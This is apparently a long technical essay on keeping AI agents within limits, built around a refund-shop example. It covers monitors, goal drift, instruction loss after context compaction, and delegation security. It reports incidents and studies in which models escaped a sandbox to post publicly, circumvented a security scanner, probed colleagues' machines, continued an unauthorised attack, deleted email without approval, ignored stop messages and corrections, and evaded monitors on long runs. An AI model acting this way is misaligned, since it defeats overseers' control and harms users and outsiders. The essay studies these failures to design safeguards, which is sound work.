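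The refund rule, "Every customer with a valid claim eventually receives her money", is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the shop could still pay her tomorrow, so no finite record can prove that the shop has broken the rule. Schneider makes this point about access to shared resources, and observes that a maximum waiting time turns the rule into a safety property. With a 14-day deadline, the shop would break the rule at a definite time. But a monitor that can only stop the assistant could not enforce that deadline, because stopping the assistant on day 14 would not pay the customer.

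Rules against leaking information fall outside the class for another reason. Whether a reply reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have replied if the secret had been different, and a monitor can check only the run that happened.

Schneider also points out that any gate enforcing a stricter rule enforces the original one. At the extreme, a gate that blocks every refund enforces the $200 limit perfectly. LeanGuard's read-only test came uncomfortably close to this.

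In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that monitors able to suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce every safety property and some other rules, including some that require something good to happen eventually. A refund gate with these powers could hold the first two chair refunds until the whole claim was clear, or pay an overdue refund itself. It would then have to work out which refunds are owed, which is much harder than adding up the ones already paid.

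### Wrong steps blocked, right steps missed

Zhang, Kweon and Han measured this limit in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (September 2026). They gave an agent a procurement project whose steps depended on one another, such as requesting quotes, choosing a supplier and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without asking the agent to redo them. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every step that was requested and due, each exactly once, and did nothing else.

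The tasks stayed the same, but the agent received information about progress in different ways. The table shows the share of successful runs for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on ten-step projects. Each figure is based on 128 runs.

| What the agent had | Without reasoning before each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps | 55% | 80% |
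| Instruction each turn saying whether to act | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

Showing the agent accurate information was not enough. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then did it again. With reasoning, the gaps narrowed considerably, and the difference between instructing the agent and enforcing the instruction was no longer significant. A gate probably matters less for this type of mistake as models improve.

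Almost all the remaining failures behind the gate were omissions, in which the agent did not complete a step it should have. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of these. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to take, and in 16 it attempted the step with a wrong code or order number. The other 35, about half, happened because the gate's record of which steps depended on which was wrong, so it blocked legitimate work. Schneider's result explains why the gate could not force the agent to act, but it does not explain these errors in the gate's records.

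When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with 1.9. If the shop's ledger wrongly showed that a customer had received $150, the gate would refuse her valid $80 claim every time, and a report of rule violations would not reveal the mistake.

The agent may also fail to notice that a step was refused. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, treated 70 of 86 refused steps as completed work. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn eliminated the problem. Without that notice, the refund assistant could tell a customer that her money was on its way after the gate had blocked the payment.

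Permitted steps can also produce a result nobody requested. When the user asked for a step that was not yet possible, the smaller model sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites and then the step. The gate allowed each call because it was valid when made. A stricter gate that also compared every call with the user's request stopped this and raised success from 88% to 96%.

A gate that has to interpret language can introduce errors of its own. This one used a language model to match each request to a step in the project. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the success rate with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. On a separate benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text when an action was due, the smaller model scored 55% with the strict gate and 63% with the transcript alone. They conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when failures are frequent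 and can be identified from the recorded state. The $200 limit should meet the second condition, since checking it takes only addition, but the study did not include budgets.

### Predicting where a sequence leads

An agent can make failure unavoidable well before it breaks any rule. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that must bring a cart of seven items, costing $469.89 in total, under $50 before checkout by removing at most five. An unguarded agent removes items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal looks like progress because it lowers the total. But even if the agent then uses its last two removals to keep only the two cheapest remaining items, at $34.00 and $16.99, the cart will be 99 cents over budget. A check at checkout would correctly block the purchase, but too late for the agent to fix the cart.

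Their guardrail borrows from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as cars and aircraft. It estimates how far from failure the agent could stay if it did its best from now on:

V(z) = max over π of [ min over t of ℓ(s_t) ]

Here *z* is the agent's internal representation of the situation, π is a way of choosing actions, and *s_t* is the actual state at time *t*. The margin ℓ is the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. If *V* is negative, no choice of actions can avoid failure. The guardrail makes the same estimate for each proposed action. If the result is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the best estimate.

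Schneider's monitors have no information about future steps. Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model as a guardrail that predicts those steps. It learned through trial and error in a simulator, so its verdicts are estimates without a guarantee. The trained model kept seven of eight test carts within budget, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget with no special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

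In the more informative driving test, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles. When the guardrail chose the actions itself, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 44.4% for a version trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions, and 85.2% for one with direct access to the simulator's exact state. A separate monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash warned too late, even when Pandya and colleagues paired it with a good fallback driver.

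The predictor recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. It also needs a simulator that reliably reports what went wrong, and it learns one fixed safety rule. The refund assistant probably does not justify this effort, because a shop can usually stop a refund and ask a person, while a car heading towards an obstacle has no time to do so.

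### Models that read the whole trajectory

Some limits, such as "Settle the complaint without working around the shop's controls", take judgement and can't be checked with a total or a formula. A trajectory monitor uses a language model to judge whether the run is still acceptable, given everything the agent has done so far. The monitor has more information than a check on one call, but it may not use it well.

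*DriftNet* (2026) reports benchmark tests in which even leading general models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when classifying complete trajectories as safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its own small trained guard scored 83.3 on complete trajectories and 84.1 on single steps. But AgentDoG, another guard in the comparison, beat its base model on trajectories and did worse on steps. A shop that wants to stop a bad refund before payment should therefore check a guard's step-level results, even if the guard scores well on complete trajectories.

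Long runs are especially hard to monitor. *TRACE* describes the difficulty as picking out rare safety cues from long, noisy records. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and the short-session scores did not predict which two.

A longer transcript does not help a monitor if the relevant fact is missing from it. When different cases produced identical transcripts, the monitors' accuracy in telling them apart stayed at about 50% at every transcript length.

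### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes trajectory monitoring in use. The company had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which told participants to submit results to a public GitHub repository.

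The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the public submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

The submission broke an explicit instruction, so not every step in this case was allowed. A check on that one action could have blocked it if the action had passed through the check. But a check on single actions would have missed the hour of attempts beforehand, which was the best warning that the model was trying to get past a restriction. In another case, the model circumvented a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these.

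Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of its actions. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This restores human oversight, but the user is often the person who most wants the task finished.

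OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that everything they missed was of low severity. OpenAI assessed its own system and published no catch rate. The model also did not always repeat the same misbehaviour in the replays, which makes the before-and-after comparison less exact.

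The "low severity" label is debatable too. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Partly through luck, neither seems to have done much damage.

OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The incidents are strong evidence that controls on single actions can miss what a persistent agent is doing, because the company had little reason to invent embarrassing failures of its own model. The evidence that the monitor fixes this is much weaker. To test it, an outside group with access to the trajectories would need to count the monitor's misses and false alarms.

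## Goals over a long run: drift, forgotten instructions and authorised change

Suppose the refund assistant spends a day working through a backlog of 300 complaints. Its instructions are to settle each claim according to the returns policy. At 9 a.m., the manager adds a message asking it not to refund anything from the clearance sale until she has looked at the claim. At 4 p.m., it refunds a $60 clearance lamp.

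Three things could have happened. After hours of angry messages, the assistant may have stopped applying the policy and started paying whoever complained most forcefully. That would be goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal without anyone authorising the change. Or the transcript may have grown too long, and the software may have replaced it with a summary that left out the manager's message. Or the manager may have reviewed the claim at three o'clock and told the assistant to go ahead, in which case the refund is correct.

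The refund call is identical each time. If a check compared it with the morning's instructions, it would block a refund that the manager has approved. Relying on the assistant's own context instead would miss a rule that the summary had dropped. Premise 2 of the argument for checking each exchange is that every rule that matters is present and in force at the check, and ensuring this on a long run takes deliberate work.

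### Measuring goal drift

Researchers measure goal drift by setting up two goals that an agent can't serve at once. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a fictional firm's investments and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. Each round represents one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. It also receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the other goal but no instructions to switch. Each stock serves only one of the goals, so the researchers can measure drift from the agent's purchases rather than from its own account of what it is doing.

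All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions merely stated the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was worse when an agent had to pursue one goal for a while and then return to another. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

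Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of drift by replacing the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the same distance between the instructions and the later decisions but left no earlier behaviour to copy, and drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. Agents therefore seem to drift mainly by continuing the pattern of earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues also advised against using the test to compare later models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

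### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents copy earlier behaviour, a bad history could mislead even a model that would not have produced it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same stock market. Their models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without reasoning. They ran each stock-trading experiment with 10 random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages arguing for the other goal. They measured drift in each round as:

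GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

If an agent has $70 of its $100 budget in stocks that serve its goal and $30 in stocks that do not, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the whole budget is invested, the score equals the share held in misaligned stocks. The score depends only on current holdings, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

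| Test | History the model starts from | Models that reliably returned or kept to the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure against the profit goal | None | All except GPT-4o-mini |
| Pressure against the profit goal | 30 rounds in which GPT-4o-mini drifted | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 |
| Emissions first, then profit | GPT-4o-mini's 16 rounds on emissions and the 10 rounds after | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
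| Emissions first, then profit | GPT-4o-mini's 32 rounds on emissions and the 10 rounds after | GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted inherited drift, and the other models' failures varied in seriousness. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally increased the drift. In the tests where the goal switched from emissions to profit, most models identified the new goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they kept the old ones, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. A refund assistant that failed in this way would judge new claims correctly but leave its predecessor's mistaken refunds in the payment queue, and a check on new decisions alone would miss them.

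The result for inherited drift under pressure comes from a single GPT-4o-mini run. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

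The study also tested whether drift could be predicted from how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy, which developers train models to follow and in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's. When a user's message contradicted the developer's profit goal, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the developer in every run. Qwen3-235B followed the developer next most often, but in other tests it drifted readily, and more than the Gemini models, which had usually followed the user. Operators therefore can't substitute a model's instruction-hierarchy score for a long test.

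### Evidence from models of 2026

All of these models have since been superseded. The closest test on recent models comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted seven models in simulation from a summary of a run in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was preparing an unauthorised attack on outsiders. Six of them frequently carried on, even though they said when asked separately that the attack would harm real people. When the summary included an explicit order not to attack, Mythos 5 still carried on in 3 of 25 runs.

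The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not continue the attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. The inherited summary probably does not fully explain the other models' behaviour, because Järviniemi and colleagues also observed such attacks in a range of similar scenarios. But the result makes it hard to argue that inherited misconduct was a problem only for 2025 models.

Two other studies cover narrower kinds of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures persona drift (changes in a model's usual manner) during long coding sessions. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped rules that conflicted with values such as security and privacy but resisted pressure to give up those values.

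In the persona study, drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, whereas violations in the coding study tended to rise over time. This difference may reflect what each study measured, but an operator who checks an agent only when it starts work could miss problems that appear later.

### How a summary loses an instruction

A drifting agent still has its instructions, but an agent can also lose them altogether. When a transcript approaches the limit of the context window, the surrounding software usually shortens it, which developers call compaction. *RECAP* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

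1. The software pauses the task and asks the model to write a handover summary of its progress, important constraints and next steps.
2. It removes the older messages, including any earlier summary.
3. It builds a new context from the original task prompt, the new summary, and the latest action and its result.
4. The agent continues, and the process repeats when the window fills again.

Some software keeps the original prompt, which protects the rules in it. A rule that arrives later can still be lost. In the backlog example, the agent keeps the manager's nine o'clock message only if each new summary repeats it.

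In a much-discussed incident in February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for superintelligence at Meta, reportedly asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported for Fortune that it started deleting her email anyway. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was apparently large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that Willison quotes on his weblog.

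Both reports rely on Yue's own account. The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why the agent continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer. A stop command needs to halt the software directly, because an agent may not act on a message in time.

### Controlled tests of compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox task with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until she approved. After the software summarised the context (compaction), a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

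The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary dropped the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The agent still sometimes broke the rule after it was repeated, perhaps because the summary had described the task as deleting email.

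Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent received a rule, worked for a while and then got a request that would break the rule. No agent broke a rule while the full text was in context. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. In a further analysis of five of the models, the violation rate was 38% when the compaction summary dropped the rule and 0% when it kept it.

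Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 rarely broke rules after its own summaries, but broke them in 53% of runs when working from a summary by DeepSeek's model.

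Violations of rules specific to an organisation rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for general safety norms that models already tend to follow. Violations of one such rule, a $100 limit on purchases much like the shop's refund rule, rose by 43 points. A model would not have learned from its training that this shop requires approval above $100. But Chen deliberately used short summaries, so products that allow longer ones may lose fewer rules. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived increased from 23% to 88%.

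The location of a rule matters even more. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was in a user's instruction, but caused no additional violations when the same policy was in the system message, which the software preserves.

### Why ordinary tests miss the loss

An agent can lose its rules and still do well at its task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four recent models on long research and programming tasks. In one benchmark, agents must rebuild an existing program without copying it, accessing the internet or basing the new version on the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

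For the two models with very large context windows that compacted often enough to test, task scores barely changed with how often they compacted. An agent that forgets the code it has written can reread its files, but the three rules existed only in the context. Salle and colleagues measured the loss of these rules on just two programming tasks, so the exact fractions are uncertain. But they found a similar bias in records of real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to change about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

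The refund assistant could similarly settle all 300 complaints while ignoring the manager's message from noon onwards, and a dashboard that counted closed cases would still show every complaint as closed.

A common remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary and add them back afterwards. Wang and colleagues built a separate tool that extracts a user's constraints before compaction and appends them to the new context. It kept more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. Chen copied each rule back into the context unchanged, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in the main test. Either method is light enough for the shop to use after every summary, but a rule that must never fail, such as the $100 limit, should still be enforced in the refund tool's code.

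### Letting an authorised change through

An agent that works for a shop should change its goal when the shop changes its policy. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents do this by having an agent pursue profits for 15 rounds and then editing its instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning.

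Success in this test meant an average drift from the *old* goal of more than 0.8. In the earlier tests, the same score would have been a serious failure. A drift score is therefore useful only if the check can identify the currently authorised goal.

The test was also harder than a typical policy change, because Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions without saying so in the conversation. After 15 rounds of contrary behaviour, an agent might overlook the edit. Announcing the edit would probably help, but they did not test this.

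*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) offers some indirect support for giving agents an explicit rule about change. Ye gave agents several equivalent groups of tools and secretly changed which group was reliable. A prompt telling the agent to reuse whatever had last worked, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's score for choosing the right group from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models hardly changed. The support is limited because adapting to a failing tool is different from accepting a manager's decision, and because GPT-5.5 completed most tasks even without the prompt by also calling other tools.

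An agent may ignore even an explicit correction. Anthropic lists five example shortcomings of Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher and labels three of them "Ignored correction". These examples don't show how often this happens, but an operator who sends an agent a change should confirm that the agent has adopted it.

### Building a goal check

The design below combines lessons from these tests. Researchers have tested several of its parts, but not the whole design, and the signed changes are untested.

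It starts with a record of the goal and limits, stored where the agent can read it but can't edit it:

```
goal:      settle claims according to the returns policy
limits:    refunds over $100 need a manager's approval
           no customer receives more than $200 in a month
           clearance refunds wait for the manager's review
version:   7
approved:  shop manager, 9:00 today
```

The software copies this record into the agent's context at the start and after every summary. A separate check compares the agent's recent actions with the record periodically and before any action that is hard to reverse. Ordinary code can check the exact limits, and a language model can judge whether 40 generous refunds in a row still follow the policy.

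The check should examine what the agent does, not just what it says its goal is. Arike and colleagues found that agents' descriptions of their goals agreed fairly well with their measured drift, but the newer models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested could describe the harm correctly when asked and still proceed. The check should also cover what the agent has left undone, such as cancelling wrongly approved refunds.

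The judge model should start with a fresh context. It would receive the current record, the recent tool calls and their results, and relevant facts such as the payment ledger, but not the agent's full transcript or explanations. A judge that read a long history of bad decisions might start to treat them as normal, just as agents inherit drift. It might also accept the agent's bad justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues note Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed misconduct in an earlier incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

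A judge without the full history may misunderstand a legitimate exception. If a manager approved a refund outside the policy, the judge needs the approval record and should be able to look it up in the shop's systems instead of asking the agent for an explanation. Whether judges inherit drift from transcripts is an open question, so a shop could test judges with and without the full history on past cases.

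Another practical choice is when to check for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an outside supervisor that intervenes during the task, because a check at the end may find drift only after much wasted work. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a lighter tool for coding agents that scores drift against stored examples of behaviour each time the user sends a prompt. This timing suits a conversation, but an agent that worked all day after one prompt would get only one score. For the backlog, a check after every 20 claims and after every summary would be more useful.

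### Signing a change of goal

The record also has to change when the manager changes her mind. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that software can verify. The manager's approval system could sign each new version of the record, and the check would apply these rules:

```
accept a new version only if
  the signature is valid
  AND the signer has authority over the rule being changed
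  AND the version number is higher than the current one
  AND the change has started and has not expired
```

Suppose the manager raises the approval limit from $100 to $150 for the last week of December. Her signed change becomes version 8, the software tells the assistant that the old limit no longer applies, and the refund tool accepts a $130 refund without separate approval. On 1 January, the increase expires and the same refund needs approval again. A customer's message saying that "the manager has raised the limit to $150" does not change the limit, because the message has no valid signature. Checking the version number stops an old approval from working if somebody resends it after the manager has withdrawn it.

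This lets the check distinguish the three explanations for the clearance refund:

| What happened | Approved record | Rule in the agent's context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Still requires review | Present | Pause the agent and review its recent refunds |
| Lost instruction | Still requires review | Missing | Restore the rule and review refunds since the summary |
| Authorised change | New signed version permits the refund | Updated | Allow the refund |

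The check should also flag cases where the record has changed but the agent still follows the old version. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as remaining in force until someone revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. The record makes each of these events explicit. A signature only proves who approved a change, so if a manager signs a bad policy, the system will enforce it. The agent must not have access to the signing key, or it could approve its own changes.

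### Whether better models make these checks unnecessary

One could argue that a shop should just wait for better models. All four models drifted in the 2025 test, but every newer model withstood direct pressure in the stock-trading test published the following year. Larger context windows postpone compaction, and developers can train models to follow instructions for longer. OpenAI found that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs, but published no figures for the improvement.

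The results on inherited drift are the main reason to doubt this argument. The models that withstood direct pressure looked reliable until they received another agent's history, a weakness that tests from a clean start would have missed. Real agents often continue work begun by another model or by an earlier version of the same model. The UK results suggest that several of the strongest models of 2026 can still continue misconduct that they recognise as harmful.

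Better memory can't restore a rule that the software has deleted. A better model may write more complete summaries, but GLM-5.1's poor results with another model's summary show that the agent using a summary can't always make up for what it leaves out. If a manager changed the policy an hour ago, no model can learn that from a context that predates the change.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that strongly resist drift may also resist correction, which could make authorised changes harder. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure and also accepted a new one, so an agent can do both, but an operator needs to test for each.

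Better models are a good reason to run an expensive judge less often, especially if the agent has performed well when continuing from realistic, imperfect histories. There is less reason to drop the approved record, which takes little work to maintain and is still necessary however well the model remembers. For the shop's usual short conversations, limits in the refund tool and rules in the system message are probably enough. The day-long backlog justifies the additional check because one early mistake could affect hundreds of later refunds.

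## Delegation: keeping limits and authority intact between agents

Suppose the shop replaces its payments agent with two. The card agent refunds purchases made by card, the credit agent refunds purchases made with store credit, and each has its own refund tool and ledger. A customer reports four broken $100 lamps, two bought by card and two with store credit. The front assistant, which talks to customers, sends each pair to the right agent and tells both that she may receive up to $200 this month. Each agent makes two $100 refunds, so she receives $400.

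Every check passes because no refund is over $100 and each ledger totals exactly $200. A running total was enough for one agent, but the shop now has two totals. This breaks premise 2, because neither check included the whole rule. Both agents received the $200 figure, but neither was told that it was a single allowance they shared.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, describes the same failure with purchases. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, allows each to buy one, and ends up with two items.

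### What a handover has to pass on

A safe handover passes on the rules, narrows the second agent's authority to its part of the task, and makes all the agents draw on one budget. For the card agent, it might look like this:

```
task:      settle the claim for two lamps on order 2290
rules:     refunds over $100 need a manager's approval
           clearance refunds wait for the manager's review
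may do:    card refunds on order 2290, and nothing else
budget:    the customer's shared $200 for this month
based on:  approved record, version 7
expires:   6 p.m. today
```

The software should copy the rules from the approved record word for word. If the front assistant restated them, it could drop one, as the summaries in Chen's tests did.

Zhou and Zhang argue that narrowing authority should begin even earlier, with the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan π that does the job well enough and whose required permissions, A(π), are all among the agent's granted permissions, G (A(π) ⊆ G). It should also prefer plans that expose less. Suppose the front assistant wants to ask a courier company's agent whether someone dropped the parcel. It could send the customer's whole file or only the tracking number. If it considers only sending the whole file, access to that file will look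 necessary.

Budgets need more care than other permissions because copying a budget increases what the agents can do together. Two agents with copies of a $200 allowance can spend $400, whereas two agents with permission to read the same order can read nothing that one of them couldn't read alone. If the total budget is *B*, the agents' limits must add up to no more than *B*.

The simplest solution is to give each agent $100. They then don't need to coordinate, but if the customer has $150 of valid claims on her card and $50 on store credit, the card agent will refuse $50 that the shop owes her. A shared budget avoids this:

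```
before each refund, in one indivisible step:
  if paid + reserved + amount ≤ 200, reserve the amount
  otherwise, refuse
after the refund tool responds:
  paid:     move the amount from "reserved" to "paid"
  failed:   release the amount
  unknown:  keep it reserved
```

Zhou and Zhang extend LeanGuard's reservations from one agent's calls to several agents. The check and the reservation must happen in one step, or two agents could claim the same $100.

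Retries can also exceed the budget. Payment software usually prevents double payments by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across retries. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If a card refund times out, the front assistant might ask the credit agent to pay instead, and the new request would have a new identifier, so the customer could be paid twice. Attaching the identifier to the broken lamp instead of the refund call would probably catch the duplicate.

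Limits can also disappear when software turns them into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the permission, finds it genuine, and would let the agent send anything to anyone. They state the requirement as:

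α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, *E* gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates the effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls may be stricter than the policy but never looser. A token containing only "may issue refunds" would fail this test.

### The confused deputy and capabilities

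Computer scientists call a version of this problem the confused deputy. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used its own authority to do something the user had no right to request.

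The card agent could become a confused deputy too. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the manager has approved a $180 refund, and the front assistant repeats this in the handover. The front assistant can't issue refunds, but the card agent can. If the card agent trusts the message, the customer gets $180 without any approval.

Capability-based systems avoid this by combining the request with the authority for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits a particular use of it. Hardy's compiler would have needed the user to supply a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing records. In the shop, the manager's approval system would issue a capability for one refund of up to $180 on order 2290. The card agent would have no general power to make large refunds, so a customer's claim of approval would have no effect.

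The holder of a capability can usually pass on a weaker version. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that use cryptography to prevent further delegation from adding permissions. This reliably limits authority, but it would not have prevented the $400 payout, because two $200 tokens are each no stronger than the original. The token therefore has to point to the shared budget instead of containing its own copy of the amount.

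### Authenticated delegation

If the second agent belongs to another company, it also needs to verify who granted the authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme based on two widely used standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar read their flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of the user's identity.

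The scheme works as follows:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets its own identity token. This can also list what the agent can and can't do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both identity tokens and states what the agent may do for her. It also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.
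4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which verifies them before granting access.

In the shop, the chain of grants might look like this:

| From | To | Authority | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Front assistant | Settle claims under the returns policy | End of the day, or when the manager revokes it |
| Front assistant | Card agent | Refund two lamps on order 2290 from the shared budget | When the claim closes, or when the first grant ends |

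South and colleagues also describe how one agent can pass its limits to another. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its own permissions in plain language. The accounting agent replies with an exact version, such as read-only access to two named columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it. The approval step gives them a chance to notice a misunderstanding before any data is shared.

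South and colleagues don't consider plain-language instructions reliable enough to enforce limits on their own. A language model can help turn "don't touch the financial folders" into exact permissions, but a person should review the result, and ordinary software should enforce it. The researchers concede that reviewers can miss subtle errors and that an attacker might manipulate the model into writing a policy that is too broad. Signing in separately to every service is also slow, and identity providers could track what a person's agents do across many services. South and colleagues proposed the scheme but did not test whether it prevents mistakes.

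Revoking a grant doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can block future access, but a submitted request can be stopped only if the service carrying it out cooperates. If the manager revokes the card agent's authority at 3 p.m., the agent can't start another refund, but one already with the bank may still go through. Customer details the agent has already sent to a courier can't be taken back.

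An agent may also receive authority from more than one source. VERA, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, lets an operator revoke a single link in the chain of delegation. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as another independent chain still authorises it. The shop could therefore cut off one faulty front assistant without disabling the card agent for the rest.

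A clear chain of authority also matters legally. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its systems. A shop that delegates refunds to agents probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming one of them.

### Constraint drift

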